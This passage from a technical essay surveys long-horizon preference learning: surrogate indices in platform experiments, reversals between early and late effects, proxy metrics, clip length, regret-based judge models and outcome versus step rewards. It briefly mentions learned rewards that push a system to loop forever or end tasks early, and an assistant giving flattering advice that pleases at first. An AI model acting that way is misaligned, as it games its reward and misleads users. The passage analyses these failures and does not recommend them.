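The company would launch a version if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Under this rule, decisions based on the index agreed with decisions based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the versions that passed on the index, 79% also passed at 63 days (the precision). Of the versions that passed at 63 days, 65% also passed on the index (the recall). No version that passed on the index had a significantly negative measured effect at 63 days.

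The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because most versions made no detectable difference. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a forecaster who always answered "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time without looking at any data. The only reading of "agreement" that fits the other numbers is making the same launch decision, and on that reading the 95% compares even less favorably with a constant forecast. About 86.5% of the index results were not significant, 7.5 percentage points more than at 63 days, so the two methods could have agreed on whether an effect was positive, negative or undetectable for at most 92.5% of versions.

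The share of versions that deserved a launch, p, follows from the precision and recall. The index misses 0.35p and would wrongly launch about 0.17p, so it disagrees with the 63-day decision in 0.52p of cases. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of nearly 10%, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed about 90% of the time. Of roughly 105 versions worth launching, the index found about 68 and missed 37, and it would have launched 18 others. The index is clearly useful, but the precision and recall describe its performance better than the agreement rate does.

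The test was also easier than a real forecast. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so any chance fluctuation in those two weeks affects both the prediction and the result it is checked against. Predicting only days 15 to 63 would have avoided this overlap. But the 63-day results are noisy too, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in those results rather than in the index. The two estimates of an effect hardly differed on average, so the index showed little sign of systematic error over this span.

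Missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week experiments would make up for the missed launches, and the shorter cycle could increase the number of experiments by up to 300%. A preference learner could also compensate by collecting more early labels if those labels were merely noisy.

The method can also work over longer horizons. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index, which predicts long-run revenue from early data, to decide which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Short-run revenue was a poor goal in itself, since targeting customers to maximize it over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing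 practice.

### When early and late effects differ

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the long-run measure itself. But they generally judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, and a surrogate can do that while being far off about the size of an effect, as with early employment in Riverside, which also had the right sign.

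The reversals that participants did know of mostly involved the quality or relevance of content, aggressive efforts to make money from game players, or pricing. Some of the best-documented reversals appear below, along with cases in which only the size of the effect changed. Two of these reversals come from an earlier workshop report, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

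| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality filters for some users, including those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements | After 1 month, more activity by most measures (posts shown up about 0.4%) | After 2 years, less activity |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
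| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | By 3 months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group |
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily active users up 7% | Daily active users up 2.5% |
| Pandora, a music service, varied the amount of advertising | Effects measured after 2 months | After 1 year, effects could be more than twice as large |

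An experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing suggests why quality is a common source of reversals. Bing made its results less relevant for some users. They refined their searches more to complete the same task, which can look like enthusiasm in a count of searches. Gradually they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. People can click on a bad headline in a second, but they need to see many before they learn that a service wastes their time, so early data includes the clicks but little of the learning. Aggressive monetization in games follows a similar pattern, with revenue rising immediately and players leaving later.

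In pricing, however, Airbnb traced its reversals to a bias connected with how many days ahead guests book. This is a fault in the measurement, and it could affect an experiment even if no guest ever changed their mind.

These cases weaken the idea that a long horizon alone makes short-run measurements unreliable. The YouTube reversal appeared within three months, while the Pinterest effect kept its sign in an experiment that ran for more than a year. How quickly users discover the effects of a change matters more than the length of the horizon. Users often discover the effects of an assistant's advice slowly. Flattering or overconfident advice is pleasant to read on the first day, but its faults may take months to show, much as Bing's users needed time to notice the worse results.

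It is uncertain how rare reversals are. Participants thought that the published literature exaggerates their frequency, because a reversal makes a better story. But Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies do not choose long experiments at random. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if they see very large good or bad effects, and keep long experiments for the most important changes. Microsoft's search would also have missed any reversal in which one of the two effects was too small to be significant. Short experiments also include too many heavy users, because people who rarely visit may not appear during the test.

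The surrogacy assumption also fits permanent changes poorly. It suits a one-time treatment, such as a six-week course, that affects later outcomes only through its early effects. A change to a ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after the measurements end, so its effects in the first two weeks cannot account for all of its later influence. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with treatments that developers keep revising during the experiment. Both problems apply to an AI assistant that people use every day, so similar forecasting difficulties may arise when developers adjust a chatbot's model or standing instructions.

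### Rewarding behaviour that predicts return visits

All these studies used the surrogate for measurement. Using one as a training signal is riskier, because training then favors whatever raises it. A participant at the 2026 workshop gave an example. Past experiments may show that people who are active on day 7 are more likely to be active on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

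In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google (2022) tried this riskier use in live tests. They wanted to train a recommender to turn occasional users into frequent ones, but that change was too rare and too slow to serve as a reward. Of 2 million occasional users, only about 2.3% became frequent users within five months. When they extended the period to ten months, the median time to make the change was 14 weeks. So they looked for behaviour in the first four weeks that predicted the change.

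Their candidates included the variety of topics a user watched or read, how often she returned to the same items, and the time between her visits to each type of page. A model using all of them predicted who would become a regular with an AUC of about 0.6 to 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen future regular above a randomly chosen user who stayed occasional, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two measures were consistently among the most informative: the time between visits to the homepage and the entropy of the topics consumed. If a share pᵢ of a user's items belongs to topic i, the entropy is

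D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0.69 for a user who divides her attention equally between two topics and 1.61 for one who divides it equally among five. As users became regulars, their entropy rose, but the number of different topics per item consumed fell, because they also kept returning to their favourites. A developer who measured diversity by topics per item would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what to encourage.

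Wang and colleagues then ran a live test in which they multiplied the recommender's usual reward for an item by exp(5 × the change the item caused in the user's entropy, D). This multiplied the reward by about 1.65 for an item that raised entropy by 0.1, and by about 0.61 for one that lowered it by 0.1. A measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting both rose compared with the old recommender, and the improvement grew during the test. In another test, they multiplied an item's reward by eleven if the user came back to the homepage soon afterwards and found something she spent time on. This also raised visiting, mainly among occasional users.

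The diversity result is the stronger evidence for surrogates, because variety and visit frequency are different behaviours, and rewarding one could easily have failed to increase the other. Quick returns to the homepage are closer to being the same behaviour as frequent visits. Both results also show that a surrogate can be useful without predicting individuals well. An AUC of 0.6 is little help in predicting whether a given user will become a regular, but a recommender that makes millions of decisions can benefit from a weak signal if acting on it increases visits on average. Only the live tests could establish that it did, since the original association might have arisen because people who like variety also tend to visit more often.

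### Choosing a proxy

Companies often have dozens of early measurements and must decide which to rely on. Comparing people who score high on a measurement with people who score low can be badly misleading, because people with more free time, for example, use a service more both now and later. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, several sophisticated methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The workshop participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, where random assignment removes such differences between groups. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) is a recent attempt to infer long-term effects from all of a company's experiments.

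Chance differences between groups can also make past experiments misleading. If the people assigned to a new version happen to be heavy users, they will click more and stay longer even if the version does nothing. Across many small experiments, this makes clicks look like a good proxy for staying. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid the problem by splitting the users in each experiment into parts. They choose the winning version using some of the parts and measure its long-run benefit in the part left out, so the luck that affected the choice does not affect the measured benefit.

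One method scores a proxy by how much a company's long-run goal would have risen in total if the proxy had decided every past experiment. This is a stricter test than correlation, because even a proxy that correlates strongly with the goal can favour product versions that don't improve it. Across 123 past experiments at Netflix, a new decision rule would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%, and the company adopted the rule.

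Sometimes the real goal is measurable during the experiment but responds too weakly to be much help. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

decision score = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the goal

In 15 Netflix experiments with 50 arms, clicks were used as a proxy for plays. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. The best way to weight the two metrics depended on the size of the experiment. Below about 2 million people per arm, it was best to use clicks alone. At 5 million people per arm, the best split was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it was about 10% clicks and 90% plays. A proxy becomes less useful as more data makes the goal easier to measure.

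Chou's simulations also show that when a company keeps relying on an imperfect proxy alone, its rate of false positives (launches of versions that do nothing for the goal) rises as its experiments get larger. In a larger experiment, noise is less likely to hide an irrelevant effect on clicks, so the company is more likely to see the effect and confidently launch the version. This is the same kind of systematic error as in the one-minute verdicts on the language app.

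Applying these methods to a chat assistant would require a collection of suitable long-run experiments, which few companies have. Sigerson and colleagues note that estimating an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. The experiments must also resemble the new case. A relation learned from changes to notifications may not hold for changes to ranking, so one learned from language lessons might be of little use for predicting the effects of advice on careers or friendships. A few long-run experiments are enough to check an existing surrogate, though, and participants thought these were worth running.

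### Later use and what users want

Nearly all the platform studies predict some form of engagement: viewing, listening, visiting or spending. Companies want to know about these outcomes and can record them easily, but they are not the same as what users want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that return visits are only one aspect of a user's long-term experience. The woman who wants to speak Portuguese with her husband's parents would be delighted to stop using the app after a year because she no longer needed it. An index trained to predict continued use would score her success as a failure, even if all three assumptions held.

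Changes in ranking affect direct measures of how people feel differently from measures of use. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes seldom have a detectable effect on users' satisfaction with a platform. Effects on broader outcomes, such as well-being, are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook compared people who had received a major change to its ranking with people who had not. In one test, the number reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups in that survey were equal in size, the rule of thumb n = 16/d² implies that the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. So the average effect was probably small, but a change with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few people,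 such as users with eating disorders who see many videos about diets.

Mathematically, the surrogate index is not limited to engagement. Y could be a score in a conversation test, a measure of health, or a person's judgment a year later of whether the advice was good. The index would then predict something much closer to a long-horizon preference. But fitting it requires data on people whose final outcomes have been recorded. A streaming service records viewing automatically, while a developer who wants to predict fluency in Portuguese has to persuade enough former students to take a test.

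## Comparing longer stretches of behaviour

Developers can also show the judge more of the behaviour, so that she sees more of its consequences. She could compare two replies from a language tutor, two whole lessons or two terms of lessons. The length of the behaviour she sees is separate from the horizon of her preference, since she might watch a two-second clip and choose with the next year in mind. But longer clips at least contain some of the consequences, so it matters how much a learning algorithm can learn from each comparison as the clips get longer.

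### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose one tutor is better than another by 0.1 at every step, on the reward model's scale. Judges add up the steps and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Over L steps the scores differ by 0.1 × L, so the better tutor wins with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × L)). The learner has to estimate the 0.1 from the choices. Statisticians measure what one comparison contributes to such an estimate by its Fisher information, which here is

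information = L² × p × (1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the choice is. It peaks at 0.25 when both options are equally likely and falls to zero as the choice becomes certain. The L² appears because a change in the difference per step changes the total difference L times as much, and the information grows with the square of that multiplier. The last column of the table shows roughly how many comparisons give a standard error of 0.01, calculated as 10,000 divided by the information per comparison.

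| Steps in each clip | Better clip wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 62% | 5.9 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 88% | 42 | 240 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 17 | 600 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.45 | 22,000 |

Lengthening the clips therefore makes the advantage easier to estimate at first, then harder. The best length is about 24 steps, where the better tutor wins about 92% of the time. With one step, the choices are so close to coin tosses that a small advantage is hard to detect. With 100 steps, the worse tutor wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if the same tutor wins every time, the data don't show whether the advantage per step is 0.1 or 0.3.

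Comparing long clips shows which tutor is better, but not by how much. A single comparison of 100 steps is enough for a developer who only wants to know that. The size of the advantage matters when a system has to trade one quality for another, such as clear explanations for more speaking practice.

A steady advantage is also a special case. Suppose instead that the tutors differ in one habit worth 0.1, such as correcting mistakes immediately, and that at each step one of them, chosen at random, shows it. The differences partly cancel, so the total difference typically grows with the square root of L. After 100 steps it is about 1 instead of 10, and the choice is still uncertain. The average information is about 4 at 20 steps and 14 at 100, so longer clips still provide more information. But a 100-step clip provides less than 60 times as much as a one-step clip, although the judge has to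 watch 100 times as many steps.

Judges may also grow noisier as clips get longer. If their errors grow in proportion to L, the better tutor wins 52.5% of the time at every length, and the information stays at 0.25. Careless answers reduce the information most for long clips. If judges answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the information falls from 42 to about 27 at 20 steps and from 0.45 to less than 0.001 at 100 steps. The worse tutor then wins 5% of the long comparisons through carelessness alone, which makes its rare genuine wins hard to detect.

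All these numbers would be the same whether a hundred steps took a second or a year.

### Clip length in early experiments

When choosing a clip length for their simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. The loss per frame is more consistent with differences that favour one clip at some steps and the other clip at other steps than with a steady advantage for one clip. With a steady advantage, the information per step would keep rising until the clips were about 15 steps long. Their robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot.

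Rating time also influenced the choice of clip length. Judges needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but with longer ones, rating time grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, so that judges spent little of their time working out what was happening. In earlier work, people had compared whole trajectories, meaning complete attempts at a task. They report that their own experiments used about 100 times as many comparisons as that work but less than 10 times as much human time, on harder tasks.

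They also tried single frames on the robot tasks, with 700 answers from a simulated judge that always preferred the higher true reward. Single frames did much worse than clips and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. A still image cannot confuse a simulated judge, so the shortfall must come from how little information each comparison provided. Human judges also lacked context. In the Atari games they often found longer clips easier to compare, and a system trained on human choices never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

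### What a judge compares

The calculations above assume that judges add up what happens within a clip. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to do that: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." But in the racing game Enduro, the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, even before the player's car passed it. The system trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's own score, which rarely rewarded a beginner.

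Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of what judges do. In the usual account, judges compare partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. In the alternative, they compare regret, which measures how far each choice fell short of the best one available. (This is not the learner's regret of the bandit problems.) When actions have predictable results, the formula is

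regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given situation. Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination and every move costs 1, so V(start) is −10. In one clip, the van drives two moves toward the destination. In the other, it drives two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards would be indifferent. But the first van ends eight moves away and the second ends twelve away:

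- Toward the destination: regret = −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0
- Away from the destination: regret = −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4

A judge who compares the clips by regret and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model picks the van driving toward the destination about 98% of the time. Most people would presumably do the same, although neither van arrives in the clip. In another of the paper's examples, one clip stops just before a car crashes into a wall, and the other shows a car escaping with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

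A judge comparing short clips can therefore express a preference with a long horizon, because V(end) covers everything that could happen after the clip. But she has to estimate V(end), so her choice depends on the future she imagines. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference between two unfinished paths can reverse if the judge expects the more promising one to go wrong. The paper's training method for language models accounts for how the model that wrote a reasoning step would probably continue, instead of assuming a perfect continuation. It produced consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference data.

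Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on 50 people recruited online, who first learned the costs and rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Regret explained their 1,812 choices between short clips better than partial return did. The average penalty, calculated as for a reward model, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 54% and 50% for the option people chose, so even regret left much unexplained. When a more flexible model weighted each part of the formula separately, it gave the value of the final situation 94% of the weight of the rewards in the clip, and the starting situation about half the weight it has in the regret formula. So these people considered what could happen after the clip ended, but only partly corrected for where each van had started.

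The regret model also needed fewer labels. In simulations on 100 random grids, where each model learned from choices it had generated itself, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on 90 grids after 100 comparisons. The partial return model needed 1,000 comparisons to do as well. With the human choices, both models always succeeded with about 180 or more comparisons, but the regret model succeeded more often with 18 to 91.

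In further simulations with clips of 1 to 20 steps, longer clips clearly helped the partial return model but made little or no difference to the regret model. At 20 steps, the two performed about equally well. A plausible reason is that longer clips show a partial-return judge consequences that a regret judge has already taken into account. The simulations did not test clips longer than 20 steps, so they could not show whether very long clips would hurt performance.

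But regret is harder to compute, because every time the learner revises its estimate of the rewards, it also has to work out the best achievable future under the new estimate. This is manageable on a small grid but remains a research problem for a chat assistant.

### When the learner assumes the wrong model

Most systems assume partial return, meaning that judges compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. This can cause a problem even if judges do add up rewards, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between equally long clips but can reverse the goal. If each move by the van gets a reward of 1 instead of -1, the best plan is to drive forever without arriving.

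This happened with the human data. Without clips in which the trip ended early, the partial return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. The partial return model reached near-optimal behaviour when those clips were included and the reward after the end was fixed at zero.

A different problem arises when judges choose by regret but the learner assumes they compare sums of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner then estimates each action's advantage, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. If the estimates are exact, the mistake is harmless, because the highest possible total is zero and the only way to get it is to take the best action every time. Learning even becomes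 easier, because each action's advantage already reflects its later consequences.

In practice, the estimates for the best actions may be slightly above or below zero. If any loop has a positive total, the system can collect reward forever by repeating it. If every loop has a negative total, the system will try to finish, even when it should continue. Treating advantage as reward changed the final performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of those fitted this pattern. The mistake was usually mild, but Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias toward ending or prolonging a task matters when the same method is supposed to keep language models safe.

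Their analysis offers another way to understand chat assistants. RLHF usually scores each reply on its own, which is hard to justify if the score measures only the immediate reward. Under the partial return model, comparisons of single replies contain no information about how much weight people give to later rewards, however many comparisons the developer collects. But if judges go by regret, their choices already include what they expect from the rest of the conversation, and the assistant should simply pick the reply with the highest score. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so it could serve long-horizon preferences even though it looks short-sighted, if the judges foresee the consequences.

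### Training the judges

Developers can try to make people's choices fit the preference model instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. Showing the numbers and teaching the calculation both moved people's choices significantly toward the intended model. In practice, though, developers couldn't show the numbers, because calculating them requires the rewards that the system is trying to learn.

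Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly toward partial return, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them only slightly toward regret. With nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, it shows that developers who want judges to consider later consequences should word the question carefully.

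Teaching people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game with different rewards, but teaching partial return did. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was tiring, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people with no special training already fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

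A closer fit did not guarantee a better result. When people learned to judge by partial return and then compared clips from the same game, the system trained on their choices did worse than one trained on ordinary choices. The researchers attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the rewards.

### Long episodes with several qualities

Longer episodes also give judges more qualities to weigh. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A judge who must say which attempt is better overall has to weigh hygiene against success, and another judge may weigh them differently.

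The method lets judges name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two complete attempts on each one. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores the attempt on it. The robot then learns how its actions relate to all the scores, so users can ask for high scores on the qualities they want. For the toast task, judges compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels, or about five answers per pair. Each answer took about half as long as a single overall verdict, because the judge had to watch the videos only once.

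On four tasks with a real robot, the method did 38 percentage points better on average than the next-best alternative. The learned rewards also differed. In one attempt at setting a table, the rewards for separate qualities rose around the moments when the robot put down the plates, the cup and the cutlery. The reward learned from single overall verdicts spiked near the end, when the robot was not completing any major part of the task. The judges had seen everything relevant, but one answer about a whole episode gave the learner little information about which moments had led to that answer.

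The table-setting comparison is only one example, and the simulation results are less one-sided. In a task where the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for training on a similar number of overall verdicts. That difference is within the margin of error. Labels for separate qualities also weren't enough on their own, since another training method that used the same detailed reward model but averaged its scores into one number succeeded only 18% of the time.

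Combining several qualities can also make preferences circular. A judge who always prefers the lesson plan that is better on two out of three qualities may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. No single score can represent these preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average when the judge compares random moments from each policy's behaviour over an endless future.

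They prove that such a policy exists and that it needs to consider only the current situation, not the whole history. It is also easy to compute: with ten situations and four possible actions in each, there are more than a million ways to assign one action to each situation, but their exact method finds the policy by solving a problem with just 51 variables. They also give a simpler step-by-step method for larger problems and test a version with neural networks on 13 tasks. So even an endless task with circular preferences need not be hard to solve once the preferences are known.

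The proofs depend on conditions that many long-horizon preferences don't meet. Because the judge compares single moments, promises cause the same problem here as for sums of step-by-step rewards. An average over an endless future gives no weight to the first year or any other finite period. The proofs also exclude problems with two different permanent outcomes, such as speaking Portuguese for life and giving it up for good.

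## Rewarding the result or rewarding each step

In the table-setting task, a single verdict on a whole attempt taught the reward model little about which moments had led to that verdict. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. Developers can give an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, and leave credit assignment to the learner, or they can give a process reward for each step, which requires somebody to judge the steps.

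### One mistake in twenty steps

Suppose an assistant takes 20 steps to organise a user's year of Portuguese study, including booking lessons and arranging a conversation partner. At step 7, it schedules the conversation practice for an evening when she always works. The other 19 steps are fine, but after a year she still can't hold a conversation. An outcome reward scores the whole attempt zero, so a simple learner becomes less likely to repeat any of the 20 steps. A process reward would lower the score for step 7 only.

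If the developer could rerun the same year and had a good version of every step, five reruns would find the mistake. The developer would write the step numbers in binary, replace every step whose first digit is 1 in the first rerun, every step whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Reading each failure as 0 and each success as 1 would give 00111, which is 7. The five reruns could happen at the same time, so the search would take one year rather than five. But nobody can rerun a person's year, so the learner has to compare different people.

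Suppose each step offers a better and a worse option, the assistant picks between them at random, and every better choice adds one point to the student's final score. Students who got the better option at step 7 score one point more on average than those who got the worse one. The other 19 choices make scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the difference is 0.46 standard deviations. The rule n = 16/d² gives 76 students per group, or 152 in all. Each student's year includes a random choice at all 20 steps, so the same 152 students are enough to assess every step. A 40-step task would need 312 students. The number of students needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, however long each step takes.

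The number of attempts needed rises much faster with task length if a single wrong choice makes the whole attempt fail. When all 20 choices must be right, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts, and a failure doesn't show whether one step went wrong or ten. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) constructs tasks in which it proves that any learning method given only outcome labels needs at least 2^(H−2) attempts to come within 0.125 of the best possible success rate, where H is the number of steps. That is about 262,000 attempts for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

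The problem is easier for an assistant that is already competent. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 steps correctly in 36% of attempts, and 59% of its failures contain exactly one mistake. Successes and failures are both common enough to compare.

### Whether more steps need more data

In reinforcement learning theory, which studies learning from rewards, "horizon" usually means the number of steps H in an episode, or complete attempt. This is separate from the horizon of a preference, since 20 steps can take a second or a year. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that a learner needs a number of episodes that grows at least in proportion to H. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture for environments with a short, fixed list of situations and actions.

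They scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1 and ask how many episodes a learner needs to come within a given distance of the best policy. Their upper bound on that number grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. Increasing H from 20 steps to 8,000 multiplies the bound by less than 27, whereas growth in proportion to H would multiply it by 400.

Long episodes help because they contain more evidence. Each step shows one outcome of an action in a given situation, and the learner can reuse it to evaluate other policies. The method of Wang and colleagues chains recorded steps into simulated episodes and collects a real episode only when the simulation is too likely to run out of recorded steps. The number of policies it has to consider grows with a power of H, but the data needed to evaluate them grows only with the logarithm of that number.

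Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that does not depend on H but grows exponentially with the number of situations. With 10 situations and 4 actions, it is around 40¹⁰, or 10 million billion, even if the unspecified constant in the exponent is only 1. If the learner can start from any situation, the bound grows much more slowly, as a power of the number of situations.

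These results show that a task is not necessarily harder to learn just because it is longer, but they depend on assumptions that fit some long-horizon preferences better than others. Scaling the total reward suits a goal with a single result, such as speaking Portuguese in a year, but is less suitable when every day matters. An error of 0.05 is one day of a 20-day course and about 18 days of a year, but both count as equally accurate in the theorems.

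An action in a given situation must also have the same chances of leading to each result in week 1 as in week 40. If those chances differed at every step, the learner would have to treat each situation as H separate ones. Wang and colleagues' bound grows with the fifth power of the number of situations, so it would again grow with a power of H.

Finally, the list of situations has to be short. Describing a student by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether she has promised to finish the course, gives more than a million situations. The learner also sees the reward for each step separately, so these theorems don't cover a single label for a whole year.

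### One label for the whole attempt

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study that harder case. A developer has records of n complete attempts, each with one total reward between 0 and 1. The developer looks for a reward model whose step scores add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then uses those scores to train a new policy. Apart from a fixed constant, the reward model's error in predicting any policy's average total reward is at most

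H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

The symbols mean the following:

- H is the number of steps in an attempt.
- C measures coverage, or how well the recorded attempts represent what the new policy does. A higher C means worse coverage.
- |R| is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct.
- δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
- n is the number of recorded attempts.

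H^(3/2)/√n equals √(H³/n), so n has to grow with H³ to keep the bound constant. If the number of steps doubles from 20 to 40 and nothing else changes, eight times as much data is enough to keep the same bound. This is an upper bound, so a learner may need much less data.

Ren and Xie found the exact rate, apart from logarithmic factors, at which the data needed grows when each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1. Outcome labels require data in proportion to H⁴, compared with H³ for step rewards. The extra factor of H appears even in a task with two actions and no uncertainty about what happens next, so it comes from combining H rewards into one number. In the example of the 152 students, the data needed also grew with the number of steps. The exponent for outcome labels is as high as 4 partly because the total reward can now be as large as H while the allowed error stays the same. If the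 total is scaled back to between 0 and 1, the data needed grows with H², so doubling the steps quadruples it.

Both papers extend their results to comparisons between whole attempts. The growth with H stays the same, but Jia and colleagues' bound gains a factor that rises exponentially with the range of total rewards, because a comparison provides little information when one attempt is almost certain to be preferred.

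Outcome labels can also fail on very short tasks, because a complicated enough reward can make credit assignment extremely hard even between two steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which the reward depends on d features of the situation. Known methods need an amount of data roughly proportional to d² when each step has its own reward, but every method needs an amount that grows exponentially with d when a single reward covers both steps.

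### Why coverage matters more than length

The coverage number C is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the old one does. If past assistants recommended the evening course to one student in 50 and the new policy recommends it to everybody, C is at least 50. The amount of data that suffices is then at least 50 times what it would be if the two policies behaved identically. If no past student received that recommendation, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, even for a task with one step.

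Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough for learning from outcome labels. Many researchers had expected these labels to require coverage of whole sequences, which is far more demanding. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new one always picks the first. At each step, the first option is twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2. But the sequence of 20 first options is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common.

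This is surprising because a reward model could overrate the first half of some attempts by 0.3, underrate the second half by 0.3, and still fit every total. The proof uses attempts that reach the same situation at the halfway point by different routes. The same second halves can follow either route, so if the model overrates only one route, its errors can't cancel on both, and some totals won't fit. The model can still shift the same amount of reward from every second half to every first half, but that doesn't change any total.

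The argument works only if different attempts can reach the same situation. In a chat assistant, the situation is often the entire text so far, so once two conversations differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps is then essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences. In the example with two options per step, C would be about a million for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40. This doubling of the length would multiply the amount of data that suffices by eight because of H and by about another million because of C.

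Developers can limit this problem by keeping the new model close to the old one, as RLHF usually does. If every action is at most 1.05 times as likely as before, C is at most 2.7 after 20 steps and 131 after 100. A long task with a small change in behaviour can therefore be much easier to learn from old data than a short task with a large change.

### When later steps hide earlier ones

Emadi examines a different obstacle in *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026). Later steps can blur the difference an early step made, as when polishing makes good and mediocre factory parts look alike. If each stage preserves a share η of the signal, then a signal of initial strength Δ² shrinks to Δ² × η^k after k stages. With n final results, the learner can evaluate steps up to about this distance from the end:

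ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

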